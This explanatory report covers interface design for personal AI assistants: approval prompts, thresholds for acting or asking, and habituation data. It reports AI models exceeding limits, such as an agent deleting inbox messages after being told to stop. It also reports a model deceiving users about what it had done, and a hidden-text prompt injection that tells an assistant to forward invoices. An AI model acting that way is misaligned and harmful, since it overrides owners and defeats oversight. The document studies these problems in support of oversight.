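# User interface design for AI assistants that represent a single person in everyday work

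## What a personal assistant does and what its owner needs to see

A personal AI assistant is an AI system that carries out everyday tasks for one person through that person's own accounts. It reads and answers mail, arranges meetings, fills in forms, buys things and keeps notes on what the person likes. Most companies that offer such systems call them personal agents. The *owner* of an assistant is the person it works for, whose accounts, money and name it uses. The term excludes the company that runs the software and everyone else the assistant deals with, such as a colleague who receives its emails or a hotel that takes its payment.

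Earlier voice assistants generally worked from predefined commands and a fixed set of supported services, as Shivam notes in *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*. Press reports from a decade ago, recalled in Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*, estimated that hidden staff carried out about 70% of the tasks given to M, Facebook's assistant inside the Messenger app. Large language models made assistants more capable, because a model that can read a web page and plan a series of steps can use services that nobody adapted for it.

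The owner does not watch most of this work. She learns about it through an interface, such as a chat thread, a list of steps, a request for permission or a settings page, and she can correct only what she can notice there.

### How it differs from a chatbot

A chatbot can explain how to cancel a subscription, while an assistant logs in and cancels it. Observer describes this as a change in what people have to trust, from an answer, such as a restaurant recommendation, to software that acts for them by making the reservation, opening the calendar and paying the bill.

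To act for its owner, the assistant needs her logins and payment details. Companies now try to keep these away from the model. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes secure storage that lets Muse, the company's assistant, use a password without reading it, and a payment service that generates a one-time card so that the real card number stays hidden. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports a similar arrangement for the passwords that OpenAI's assistants use. These measures make it harder for a password to leak, but they do little to limit what the assistant can do once it has logged in, such as moving money from a bank account.

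An assistant also works while its owner is elsewhere. Google's Gemini Spark keeps running when the phone is locked, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* advertises work done "even while you're sleeping". Google's help page, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, warns that an owner who is offline may be unable to stop a scheduled task from completing an unintended action, and it calls her active supervision the most important protection against risk. This advice conflicts with the advertised use, because an owner can't supervise Spark while she sleeps. Spark can also run up to 15 tasks at a time, more than anyone actively supervises.

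A personal assistant also builds a long-running profile of its owner, whereas a chatbot keeps a limited record of past conversations. Meta says that Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once, for example by remembering friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations. Such a profile therefore holds facts about people who never chose to use the product.

Finally, the assistant acts in the owner's name, and other people treat its actions as hers. In a demonstration that Gizmodo described, a Google vice-president, Josh Woodward, had Spark gather material from documents, emails and chats and then draft an email in his voice. The recipient of such an email has no obvious way to tell who wrote it. The owner also bears the penalties for what the assistant does. Hindustan Times reports that Resy, an American restaurant booking platform, banned a New York venture capitalist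 after Instinct, another personal assistant, had pinged the site "hundreds of times every hour of the day" on his behalf. An owner who asks for a table can't tell from that request how often the software will contact the site.

Several personal assistants were available by the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, free for most uses. Owners talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it runs on a virtual machine, a separate simulated computer in the cloud that also holds the owner's data. OpenAI launched Dots on September 29. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as always-on agents, each with its own computer, to which the owner gives goals and limits. They run on the model GPT-6 Astra and went first to paying ChatGPT subscribers, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal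 agent*. Google's Gemini Spark works inside Gmail, Calendar, Docs and Sheets and uses a browser for other sites. Shivam describes Claude Cowork, part of Anthropic's Claude apps, as handling files, folders and connected applications and supporting scheduled workflows. OpenClaw, first published in November 2025, is open-source software that owners install and run themselves.

### One task, from request to memory

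Dana is a fictional project manager. Her assistant, also fictional, answers meeting invitations, books her work trips, pays small bills and remembers her preferences. The products above have similar features. On a Monday she types, "Get me to the Denver workshop on the 14th and back the same week, under $900, and tell the client when I land."

Along with that sentence, the language model receives general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and often *memory entries*, which are facts or inferences about Dana kept for later sessions. The program around the model adds these, and whether Dana can see them depends on the product. Spark, for example, can apply a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for something like travel booking, without the owner asking for it, and Google says that the interface shows the relevant skills, connected apps and files. From a list like this, Dana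 could learn that the assistant had opened her travel folder, but not which line in which file made it rule out the evening flight.

The model then produces a plan: check the calendar around the 14th, find the workshop's address in her mail, compare flights, book one, reserve a hotel, write to the client. Spark's progress panel marks each step as completed, current or planned, so an owner who looks in time can catch a wrong step before it happens. Dana might notice that the plan has her staying on the wrong side of the city, but she cannot notice an option the model dropped. For example, if an outdated memory entry led the model to skip every hotel near the venue, the plan still reads "reserve a hotel".

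The assistant carries out the plan through *tool calls*. Each is a single operation that the assistant has another program perform, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A language model only produces text, so it cannot search or change Dana's calendar directly. Instead, it writes a structured request that names a tool and gives the inputs, such as a calendar search with a start date and an end date. The surrounding program runs the request and adds the result to the model's working text. The model uses the result to write the next request, and the loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. A trip like Dana's can easily take dozens of rounds.

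Many of these calls only read information. Google gives owners a list of the files that Spark has read or updated, and owners can open its remote browser to watch it or take over. Google says that Spark asks for confirmation before some actions that change something, including sending messages, modifying the owner's data, making purchases and submitting web forms. An *approval prompt* is a request like this, which lets the owner allow or deny one action before it happens.

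When Muse's model suggests an action, a separate system named Sentinel determines whether to allow it, block it or send it to the owner, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains. The owner of such a system therefore sees only the prompts that software selects. For all other actions, she depends on an *activity record*, a log of what the assistant did, with which data and on whose authority. Meta promises a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do.

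A short request can require more than the person making it had in mind. Shivam (2026) observes in *Chatbots to always-on AI* that booking a flight may involve logging in to an airline's site, making a payment and accepting terms, each of which can need a different level of access. Dana asked to get to Denver, and in the process she agreed to an airline's terms. The airline may also have received her personal details, since Google says that Spark can pass a website the owner's name, contact information, files and preferences.

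A list of calls also doesn't necessarily show who made them. According to Hindustan Times, Reuters reported in September that Meta had tested a "human concierge" in which contractors quietly placed some of the phone calls made through Muse. Meta had switched the test on for half of its employees, so a stranger might have heard the details of their calls. A vice-president later conceded that starting without proper disclosures "was a miss". The company rolled the feature back.

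An assistant can also be attacked through what it reads. In *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in that material to make the assistant serve someone other than its owner. The attack is possible because tool results enter the same body of text as the owner's request, and models do not reliably keep the two apart. Suppose a hotel offer in Dana's inbox contains a line of white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward her recent invoices to an outside address. Dana sees only the offer, but the assistant also reads the instruction. Google lists a nearly identical case among its examples, and Meta admits in its *Muse Spark safety and preparedness report* that Muse Spark, the model behind Muse, is, like many of its peers, susceptible to such attacks when it works as an agent. If the attack on Dana succeeded, the only sign in her interface might be one extra sent message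 in a long record.

When the work is done, the assistant reports that it has booked the flight, reserved the hotel and scheduled the message to the client. For actions in Google's own office programs, Spark's confirmation links to where the owner can reverse the change. But the report is text generated by a model and can be false. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped a planned successor to GPT-6 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. By OpenAI's own assessment, the model that Dots use is much better aligned. Even so, the airline's booking reference is better evidence for Dana than the assistant's statement that it booked the flight.

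In the last step, which is the easiest to miss, the assistant may store something from the trip, for example that Dana likes early flights. That may be true, or she may have taken the early flight because it was the only one under $900. Muse's owners can tell it to forget specific things, but Dana can only ask for that if she knows the entry exists, and she may first learn of it months later when a 6 a.m. departure appears in another plan. The trip can also leave an open task. In one of Google's examples, Spark runs on a schedule, notifies the owner of a delayed flight and proposes a new itinerary, so the cycle can start again without a new request.

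### Trust and amplification

The usual starting point for deciding how much of this Dana should check is *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 article by the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See. They treated trust as a person's attitude towards something that is supposed to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. They were concerned with whether trust matches what the machine can do, and more trust is no improvement if the machine's abilities do not justify it. *Calibrated trust* is therefore reliance that rises and falls with how reliable the assistant is on the task at hand.

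An owner can rely on an assistant too much or too little. Suppose Dana's assistant handles 99 of 100 routine invitations correctly but only 80 of 100 trips. If she lets both through unread, she relies on it too much for travel, and one trip in five goes wrong without her noticing in time. If one bad hotel leads her to check every invitation as well, she relies on it too little and spends her mornings redoing work that was fine. She needs to see how the assistant performs on each task, because no single level of trust fits both.

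Mint's *OpenAI’s Dots can act on your behalf* reports that OpenAI's tests of Dots found some moderate-severity scope violations, in which a Dot went beyond its authorisation, but no severe breaches. These results are useful to someone deciding whether to sign up, but they don't measure how well Dana's own assistant judges which of her meetings can move.

Even when an owner's trust in her assistant is well placed, she may decide less and less herself. *Amplification* means increasing what the owner can do and decide, rather than replacing her judgement, and one proposal would pursue it through a personal model built around the individual owner. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* summarises the journalist Casey Newton's trial of a Dot, which illustrates the difference. When an insurance broker wanted a form completed, the Dot found the lease, looked things up on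 city websites and went through budget papers for him, tedious work that leaves the person better equipped to answer. It also declined a radio show's request because of a clash with his schedule. If Newton had decided that existing appointments always take priority, the Dot carried out his decision. If he had not, it made a small choice about his public life, and he might have preferred to move the other appointment.

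Dana comes home from Denver and finds that her assistant has turned down a supplier's dinner, paid a $38 parking bill and stored the note "avoids evening events". When she sees the declined dinner, she needs to be able to ask *why did it do that?* The dinner may have clashed with her flight home, or the assistant may have misread the invitation. She needs the actual cause, because an explanation that is only plausible would lead her to fix the wrong thing. The parking bill raises the question *what may it do?* She did not mind the $38, but she needs to know whether the assistant would have paid $380. Products address this partly through settings. Muse's owners, for example, choose whether it may only read their mail or also send it. The stored note makes her ask *what does it know about me?*, and the answer has to include where the note came from. If the only evidence is the dinner that the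 assistant itself declined, it has recorded a preference Dana never had and will decline the next evening invitation too.

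## When the assistant should act, ask or stay silent

Dana's assistant declined the supplier's dinner invitation without asking her. It could have asked first, or left the invitation for her to answer. Software designers faced this choice long before large language models, and their work shows what it depends on.

### Maes's two thresholds

In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok of the MIT Media Laboratory built one program that sorted its user's email and another that answered meeting invitations. Maes returned to mail and meeting agents in a 1994 article, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. According to the lecture notes in Brandeis University's *Agents*, the article dealt with how such a program learns enough to help and how its user comes to feel comfortable handing work over to it.

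The programs learned by recording what the user did with each message or invitation, along with a description of the situation. For a meeting, the description had 32 details about the meeting itself, any conflicts, and the user's schedule for that day and week. When a new invitation came in, the program looked up the five most similar cases and predicted the action that scored best among them. Its confidence was high when many close matches had ended in that action, and low when similar cases had ended in different actions.

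Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, set two thresholds on this confidence score. Above the lower one ("tell-me"), the program suggested an action. Above the higher one ("do-it"), it acted without asking and added the action to a report that the user could open at any time. Below the lower threshold, it made no suggestion unless the user asked for one, and a small cartoon face in the corner of the screen looked unsure. Users set the thresholds separately for each kind of action, so they could require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse. In *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, Kozierok and Maes (1993) wrote that the user could also let the program act alone only when the meeting was at least a certain time away, which presumably left time to correct a mistake.

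Maes and Kozierok tested the calendar program on simulated data for a hypothetical group of a professor, her director and six students, whose habits were mostly based on real people and partly made up. Over several months' worth of simulated requests, all seven agents learned to predict mostly correctly. The agents were usually confident when they were right and rarely confident when they were wrong. Maes and Kozierok expected the programs to learn more slowly from real people, who are less consistent than simulated ones.

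The confidence score measured how closely a new case resembled old ones, so a score of 0.9 did not mean that the prediction would be right nine times in ten. Maes and Kozierok gave users little help in choosing the thresholds, apart from a graph of the program's past right and wrong predictions.

### Horvitz's expected-utility rule

Six years later Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), showed how to derive such thresholds by weighing benefits against drawbacks. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked on top of the Outlook mail and calendar software. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it opened the calendar with a draft appointment filled in, offered to help, or only left an icon on the screen in case she wanted help.

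Let *p* be the probability that the owner wants the action, given what the assistant has seen. A *utility* is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for her. Each option has one utility if she wants the action and another if she does not, and its expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

- acting: *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)
- asking: *p* × u(ask, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(ask, unwanted)
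- silence: *p* × u(silent, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(silent, unwanted)

The assistant should choose the option with the highest value. Each expression is a straight line when plotted against *p*. Silence usually has the highest value when *p* is low, asking when *p* is in between, and acting when *p* is high. The best choice changes where two lines cross, and setting their expressions equal gives the two crossing points.

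The lower threshold, where asking becomes better than silence, equals *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is how much worse asking is than silence when the owner does not want the action, and *b* is how much better asking is than silence when she does. The upper threshold, where acting becomes better than asking, equals *c* / (*c* + *d*), where *c* is the harm that asking prevents when she does not want the action, and *d* is how much better acting is than asking when she does.

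Suppose Dana's assistant is deciding whether to accept an invitation for her. The utilities below and the results calculated from them are illustrative and do not come from Horvitz.

| | Dana wants to accept | Dana does not want to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant accepts | 1 | 0 |
| Assistant asks | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Assistant stays silent | 0.4 | 1 |

Silence is worth 0.4 when she wants help, because she will find the invitation and answer it herself later. Asking always loses 0.2 because it takes her time and attention. If the probability that she wants help is *p*, acting is worth *p*, asking 0.8, and silence 1 − 0.6*p*. Silence is therefore best when *p* is below 0.33, asking when it is between 0.33 and 0.80, and acting when it is above 0.80.

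If the invitation is to a sales webinar and *p* is 0.2, the assistant should stay silent, because silence is worth 0.88, more than asking or accepting. If it is to a meeting with a new client and *p* is 0.6, the assistant should ask, because a question is worth 0.8, compared with 0.64 for silence and 0.6 for accepting. If it is to her team's weekly meeting and *p* is 0.9, the assistant should accept.

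Now suppose that accepting commits Dana to a nonrefundable workshop fee, so an unwanted acceptance is worth −3 instead of 0. Horvitz used a scale from 0 to 1, but rescaling or shifting all the values together doesn't change the thresholds. Acting is now worth 4*p* − 3, which is more than asking is worth only when *p* is above 0.95. An assistant that is 90% sure should therefore accept the team meeting but ask about the workshop.

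All this assumes that Dana reads the question and answers it correctly, but she may tap to approve the workshop while thinking about something else. Let *r*, the catch rate, be the share of unwanted actions that she refuses when asked, and assume that she always approves the wanted ones. A question about an unwanted action is then worth 0.8*r* − 3(1 − *r*). This is 0.8, as before, if she catches every mistake, and −3 if she catches none, the same as if the assistant had acted without asking.

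Asking is never the best choice when the catch rate *r* is below about 0.35. If the assistant could not ask, it would switch from silence to acting at *p* = 0.87, where each is worth 0.48. The better of those two options is worth least at that point, so if asking is worse there, it is worse at every *p*. At *p* = 0.87, asking is worth 0.8 × 0.87 + 0.13 × (3.8*r* − 3), which exceeds 0.48 only if *r* is above about 0.35.

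| Catch rate *r* | Values of *p* at which asking is best |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.33 to 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 to 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 to 0.90 |
| 0.35 or less | none |

Most of the change is at the lower end. Asking is worthwhile even when the assistant thinks the action is probably unwanted, provided the reader is careful enough to refuse it. If she might click "Accept" without checking, leaving the workshop invitation in the inbox is safer than showing her the button. At a measured catch rate of 13.6%, discussed in the next section, and with these utilities, Dana would be better off with an assistant that never asked about the workshop, stayed silent up to *p* = 0.87 and acted above it.

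### Where the numbers would come from

LookOut estimated *p* with a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort messages. Horvitz's group trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. The classifier continued to learn from each user, treating a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar within a set time of reading it. Horvitz reported no accuracy figure for the classifier and no experiment comparing his rule with a simpler one, so the paper provides stronger support for the rule's logic than for its performance.

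An assistant built on a language model can handle far more kinds of request than LookOut could, but it has no classifier trained for each of them. Its developers can have the model state a probability instead, but the model can write "90% sure" as easily as any other text, and the figure is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. Suppose Dana wants only 70 of every 100 workshops that the assistant rates at 96%. The assistant would book them all without asking, because 0.96 is above the threshold. Each booking would be worth −0.2 on average, whereas asking would be worth 0.8 if she answered carefully.

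Checking such estimates takes more cases than most owners have. An assistant that is right 85% of the time would get ten bookings in a row right about one time in five. Dana gets enough invitations to find out within weeks how well the assistant predicts her answers, but she may take only ten work trips a year, and mistakes on trips do the most harm. Evidence can also become scarcer as the assistant gains freedom, because once it accepts invitations by itself, nobody sees what Dana would have done. In Maes and Kozierok's design, the program learned from a case only after the user had approved the action, so it would learn little from a report that nobody opened.

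In LookOut's manual mode, the program acted only when the user clicked its icon. The user could also set it to show a red check mark whenever it would otherwise have acted, and hover over the icon to see a summary of the proposed action. An owner could run a new assistant this way for a month and compare its proposed actions with her own decisions before letting it accept anything.

The utilities are harder to get than *p*. LookOut came with default values, and users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Few people could say whether an unwanted workshop has a utility of −3 or −5. They may find it easier to say how many needless questions they would accept to prevent one mistake. In the example, a needless question lowers utility by 0.2 and a question that stops an unwanted workshop raises it by 3.8, so the 0.95 threshold means accepting up to 19 needless questions for each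 mistake prevented. For ordinary invitations, the limit is 4. A settings page could let Dana choose this number.

A language model might estimate from context how bad some of these mistakes would be, for instance that getting a non-refundable ticket wrong is worse than getting a phone call wrong. But it can't take into account Dana's promise to her daughter to be home on Thursday unless Dana has mentioned it. The rule also includes only what matters to the owner, although a careless acceptance wastes the supplier's afternoon too.

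The assistant needs permission before any of this arithmetic applies. AI Engineer's *Personal Agents*, a guide to designing such systems, weighs costs and benefits only for actions that the owner has already allowed, since an action's expected usefulness doesn't authorize the assistant to take it. If Dana has forbidden purchases, the assistant may not buy the ticket even when *p* is 0.99.

### What an interruption costs

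The 0.2 that Dana loses to each question represents the time she spends reading and answering it, and the effort of returning to what she was doing. If she could answer an invitation herself in 30 seconds, and the assistant's question also takes her 30 seconds, the assistant has saved her no time. AI Engineer recommends comparing the work an assistant removes with the work it adds, including setup, review, correction and recovery.

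The harm done by a wrong choice also varies during the day. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. When she is in a hurry, missing help does more harm, which lowers the threshold. Questions interrupt her too. Suppose that Dana is giving a presentation, so that a question is worth 0.6 to her instead of 0.8, while the other utilities for an ordinary invitation stay the same. Asking is now never the best choice, and the assistant goes straight from silence to acting at *p* = 0.63. During her presentation, it would therefore accept some invitations that it would have asked her about an hour earlier.

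The sensible alternative is usually to wait. Horvitz's group recorded how long several people spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service, and found that the delay rose with the length of the message and then levelled off. LookOut used this pattern to hold back its offers until the user had probably finished reading, and it could adjust the delay to each user's habits. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a time that depended on its estimate of how likely she was to want the help.

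Waiting for a person to decide can do harm when there is a deadline. AI Engineer describes research from 2002 on when a system should pass a decision to a person, which took into account how soon the person was likely to answer and how much harm the delay would do. In its own fictional example, a room reservation expires in 15 minutes, but the person will next review pending decisions in 75 minutes. A free extension would move the expiry to 135 minutes from now. If the person has allowed such extensions, the assistant can take one without interrupting anyone or committing anyone to the room, and leave the decision for the review.

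An assistant that works overnight needs this kind of option more than LookOut did. Dana may not answer a question sent at 2 a.m. until breakfast, and the assistant should not treat her silence as consent. It can do the parts of the task that don't commit her to anything, such as comparing fares, and have the question ready when she wakes up.

### Direct control or delegation

Horvitz's rule is based on the assumption that software should sometimes act without a command. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, disputed this in two public debates with Maes in 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates. Shneiderman coined the term *direct manipulation* in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the result at once and can reverse each step.

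His best argument was that people can take responsibility for what a computer does in their name only if they can predict what their actions will produce. He pointed to cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped. He also thought that talk of intelligent agents encouraged people to blame the computer for the failures of programmers or operators.

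A good display also lets people notice things that nobody thought to look for. Shneiderman showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders' cases on which unexpected lines of dots appeared. They turned out to be drug arrests from a single day in one county, and he doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns. If Dana sees all her invitations together, she might notice that one client has asked for four meetings in a week and is probably worried. An assistant that answers each invitation separately could hide this from her.

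Maes answered that people have more to keep track of than they can attend to, and that a better display does not reduce the amount. At some point they have to delegate, as they do with human assistants. There are also tasks they would rather not do at all. Maes said she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for it. She accepted that people who delegate give up control over details and never learn some skills, but she thought the time saved was worth it.

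When an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, Maes said she had worked on applications where errors do little harm, such as suggesting a dull web page, because she believed it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. One project from her laboratory, an online marketplace called Kasbah, did involve money. A seller could tell an agent to offer a second-hand CD at $12, go no lower than $9, and finish within two months. The minimum price limited how much the seller could lose if the agent negotiated badly.

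Shneiderman and Maes both made concessions. Shneiderman accepted software that adapts out of sight, as a car engine does, as long as users can still predict its behaviour. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said that users must be able to understand, control and bypass them.

Today's assistants exceed the limits Maes set for her argument. Her case for delegation is stronger now that an assistant can take over much more of the work people don't want, but booking the wrong flight does far more harm than suggesting a dull web page. Shneiderman's demand for responsibility fits owners who bear the penalties for what their assistants do. His remedy is harder to apply, because an owner who directs every step of a dozen tasks at once gains little from an assistant.

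LookOut combined the two approaches. Even when it acted unasked, it only filled in a draft appointment, which the user could edit before saving. If it could not work out the day, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing. Horvitz recommended doing less but doing it correctly when the system is unsure. This reduces the harm from a mistake, which is often easier than improving the estimate of *p* in his rule. If Dana's workshop registration can be cancelled for free, an unwanted registration may be no worse for her than any other unwanted acceptance, and the threshold for acting drops from 0.95 back to 0.80. This works only if she notices the registration in time to cancel it.

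### Clarifying questions from language-model agents

The only uncertainty LookOut handled was whether the user wanted to schedule something, but a request to a language-model assistant can be unclear in many ways at once. AI Engineer separates three kinds of question that a single "Allow" button tends to merge. *Clarification* establishes what the owner means, for example which of two calendars to use. *Consent* is her agreement to an ongoing activity, such as monitoring her inbox. *Confirmation* is her approval of one concrete action, such as sending this invitation to these people. An owner can confirm an email to a client without having told the assistant which client she meant.

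An assistant that is unsure what its user meant should ask only if the answer would change what it does. Dana wrote that she wanted to get to Denver and back "under $900" but did not say whether that included the hotel. If the flight costs $400 and a good hotel $300, the trip fits the limit either way, and a question would waste her time. If the flight costs $650, her answer determines which hotel the assistant can book. The assistant should therefore look up the prices first, which commits her to nothing. If it does need to ask, it should do so before it pays for the flight, because afterwards she can no longer choose a cheaper flight to leave more money for the hotel.

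Usability research suggests that commercial agents have trouble with this kind of judgement. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use Manus and OpenAI's Operator, two agents that control a computer through a chat window. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used agents like these. Each had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, chosen from planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. All three tasks depend on personal preferences that an agent can't look up.

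The participants generally managed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, and the agents impressed them. But the participants struggled with how much the agents communicated. Shome and colleagues also concluded that the agents lacked the metacognitive abilities needed for working together, roughly the ability to keep track of what one knows and how well one is doing. Both problems can occur together, because an agent can report every page it opens and still miss the one point at which it needs the owner's opinion. In Horvitz's terms, it interrupts her often without a good estimate of *p* for judging which interruptions are worthwhile.

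The agents also failed to accommodate different styles of collaboration. One owner may want to settle the whole itinerary before anything happens, while another would rather see a finished proposal and then ask for changes. The same question is more useful to the first owner, so a fixed rule for asking will suit one of them badly. The study explored these problems but did not measure the benefit of better-timed questions, and OpenAI has since built Operator into a later product. The findings are a reason to let owners adjust how often an assistant asks, but they do not establish a default frequency.

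## Approval prompts and why people stop reading them

Asking Dana about the workshop was worthwhile only if she caught more than about 35% of unwanted actions. Whether real owners catch that share depends on what a prompt shows them and how many prompts they have already answered.

### From tool call to click

Before running a tool call, the program around the model checks it against rules. If a rule requires approval, the program holds the call and shows the owner a question with buttons. The program has to enforce this pause because a model may ignore an instruction to wait. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

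Which actions need approval depends on the product and its settings. In manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. It does not ask before reading files in its working folder.

The text of an approval prompt can be the tool's name and inputs as the program copied them from the call, a sentence that a developer's template makes from them, or the model's description of what it is about to do. The owner usually can't tell which she is reading.

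Clicking "Allow" authorises the whole call, which may do far more than the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and in 31 of them the prompt showed a command instead of its effect. One example is "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever is in setup.py, a file the user may never have opened.

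A tool call can also change after the user approves it but before it runs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends tying the approval to the exact tool, file and recipient, and checking again if any of them changes.

When someone chooses "Deny", the assistant may not know whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. If Dana denies an email to a venue, she may object to the attachment, or she may not want the assistant to contact the venue at all. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a programmer who had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. After a while Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people choose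 between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

### Naming the consequence

Suppose Dana wants to hold a second workshop and types, "Book the Larimer room for the follow-up. Tell them how many people are coming, but no names." The assistant finds the venue's quote, copies her attendee sheet into a file and drafts an email. A technical prompt might look like this:

> Allow tool call?
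> `mail.send(to=contact_8841, thread=19f2, body=draft_3, files=[attendees.csv])`
> Allow / Deny

All of it is accurate, and Dana can judge almost none of it. A prompt built around the consequence would show her this:

> Send this email to Larimer Hall, outside your company?
> It accepts their quote of $1,200. According to the quote, you can't cancel after today.
> Attached: attendees.csv, copied from your client contacts, with 14 names and phone numbers.
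> You asked: "Tell them how many people are coming, but no names."
> Send / Send without attachment / Don't send / Read the email

She can now see the mistake in a few seconds because the recipient, amount, data and commitment appear next to her instruction. She can also correct the email without abandoning the booking.

The model that proposed the email should not write this text. If a prompt injection has taken control of that model, the attacker can make it describe the action as "sending the headcount to the venue". A model that nobody has attacked can also mislead Dana. If it attached the names after wrongly inferring that the venue needed them, its description will probably present them as necessary, repeating the error she is supposed to catch.

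*How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what Claude Code's automated reviewer reads, so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. Putting those messages and the results of tool calls back in made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went too far. An owner in a hurry is probably at least as easy to persuade.

Hossain and colleagues take the facts from a separate recorder, which logs the calls the agent actually makes and tracks which files it used to build others. A prompt could use this record to tell Dana that attendees.csv came from her client contacts. The recorder can't verify the price or the cancellation terms, which come from the venue's email, so the prompt should name the quote as their source and let her open it. The wording should not push her towards a decision either. In Yan's 113-person comparison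 of permission designs, the prompts described the action without recommending approval.

Hossain and colleagues tested prompts of this kind on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer saw one of four designs and judged 12 proposed actions involving email and calendars, shared documents or purchases. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
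|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with the exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of arranging it around the consequence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the consequence-based design led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When violations depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either design.

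The volunteers had reason to stay alert because half the actions were unsafe, while Dana may see one bad action in several hundred. Reading 50 detailed prompts at 33 seconds each would also take her about 28 minutes, twice as long as reading 50 short ones. Detailed prompts are therefore practical only if the assistant shows them rarely.

### Habituation

*Habituation* is the decline in people's attention to a prompt after seeing many like it. Security researchers studied it long before AI assistants existed. Hossain and colleagues recount that a 2010 field experiment found people accept consent dialogs almost automatically when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate, and that a 2012 study found few Android users paid attention to the permissions an app requested at installation, or understood them. Design can help. A large 2013 study of browser warnings found that their effectiveness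 depended strongly on their appearance and content.

The largest body of data on AI agents comes from Anthropic. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company had reported 93% five months earlier. A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive person would approve 99%.

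Anthropic compares this with how people respond to the plans Claude presents before starting work, which they reject 39% of the time. The contrast suggests that users do use judgement when a question concerns the work itself. But people may reject a plan just because they prefer a different one, whereas few have preferences about a command that lists files. The two percentages don't show how often anyone missed a dangerous request.

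To measure that, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% among testers who had seen 50 or more prompts. Even the early rate is half of what Dana would need to make a question about the workshop worth asking.

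Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, its automated reviewer, which blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused 6 that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943. The remaining 110 commands got past both.

These results have several limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been destroyed, and people may read more carefully when their own files are at stake. Anthropic's article does not state whether the timing of the dangerous command was random for each tester. If it was not, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have differed in other ways, such as clicking faster from the start. Anthropic was also studying a product it wanted to make the default, and it does not report how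 many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same test.

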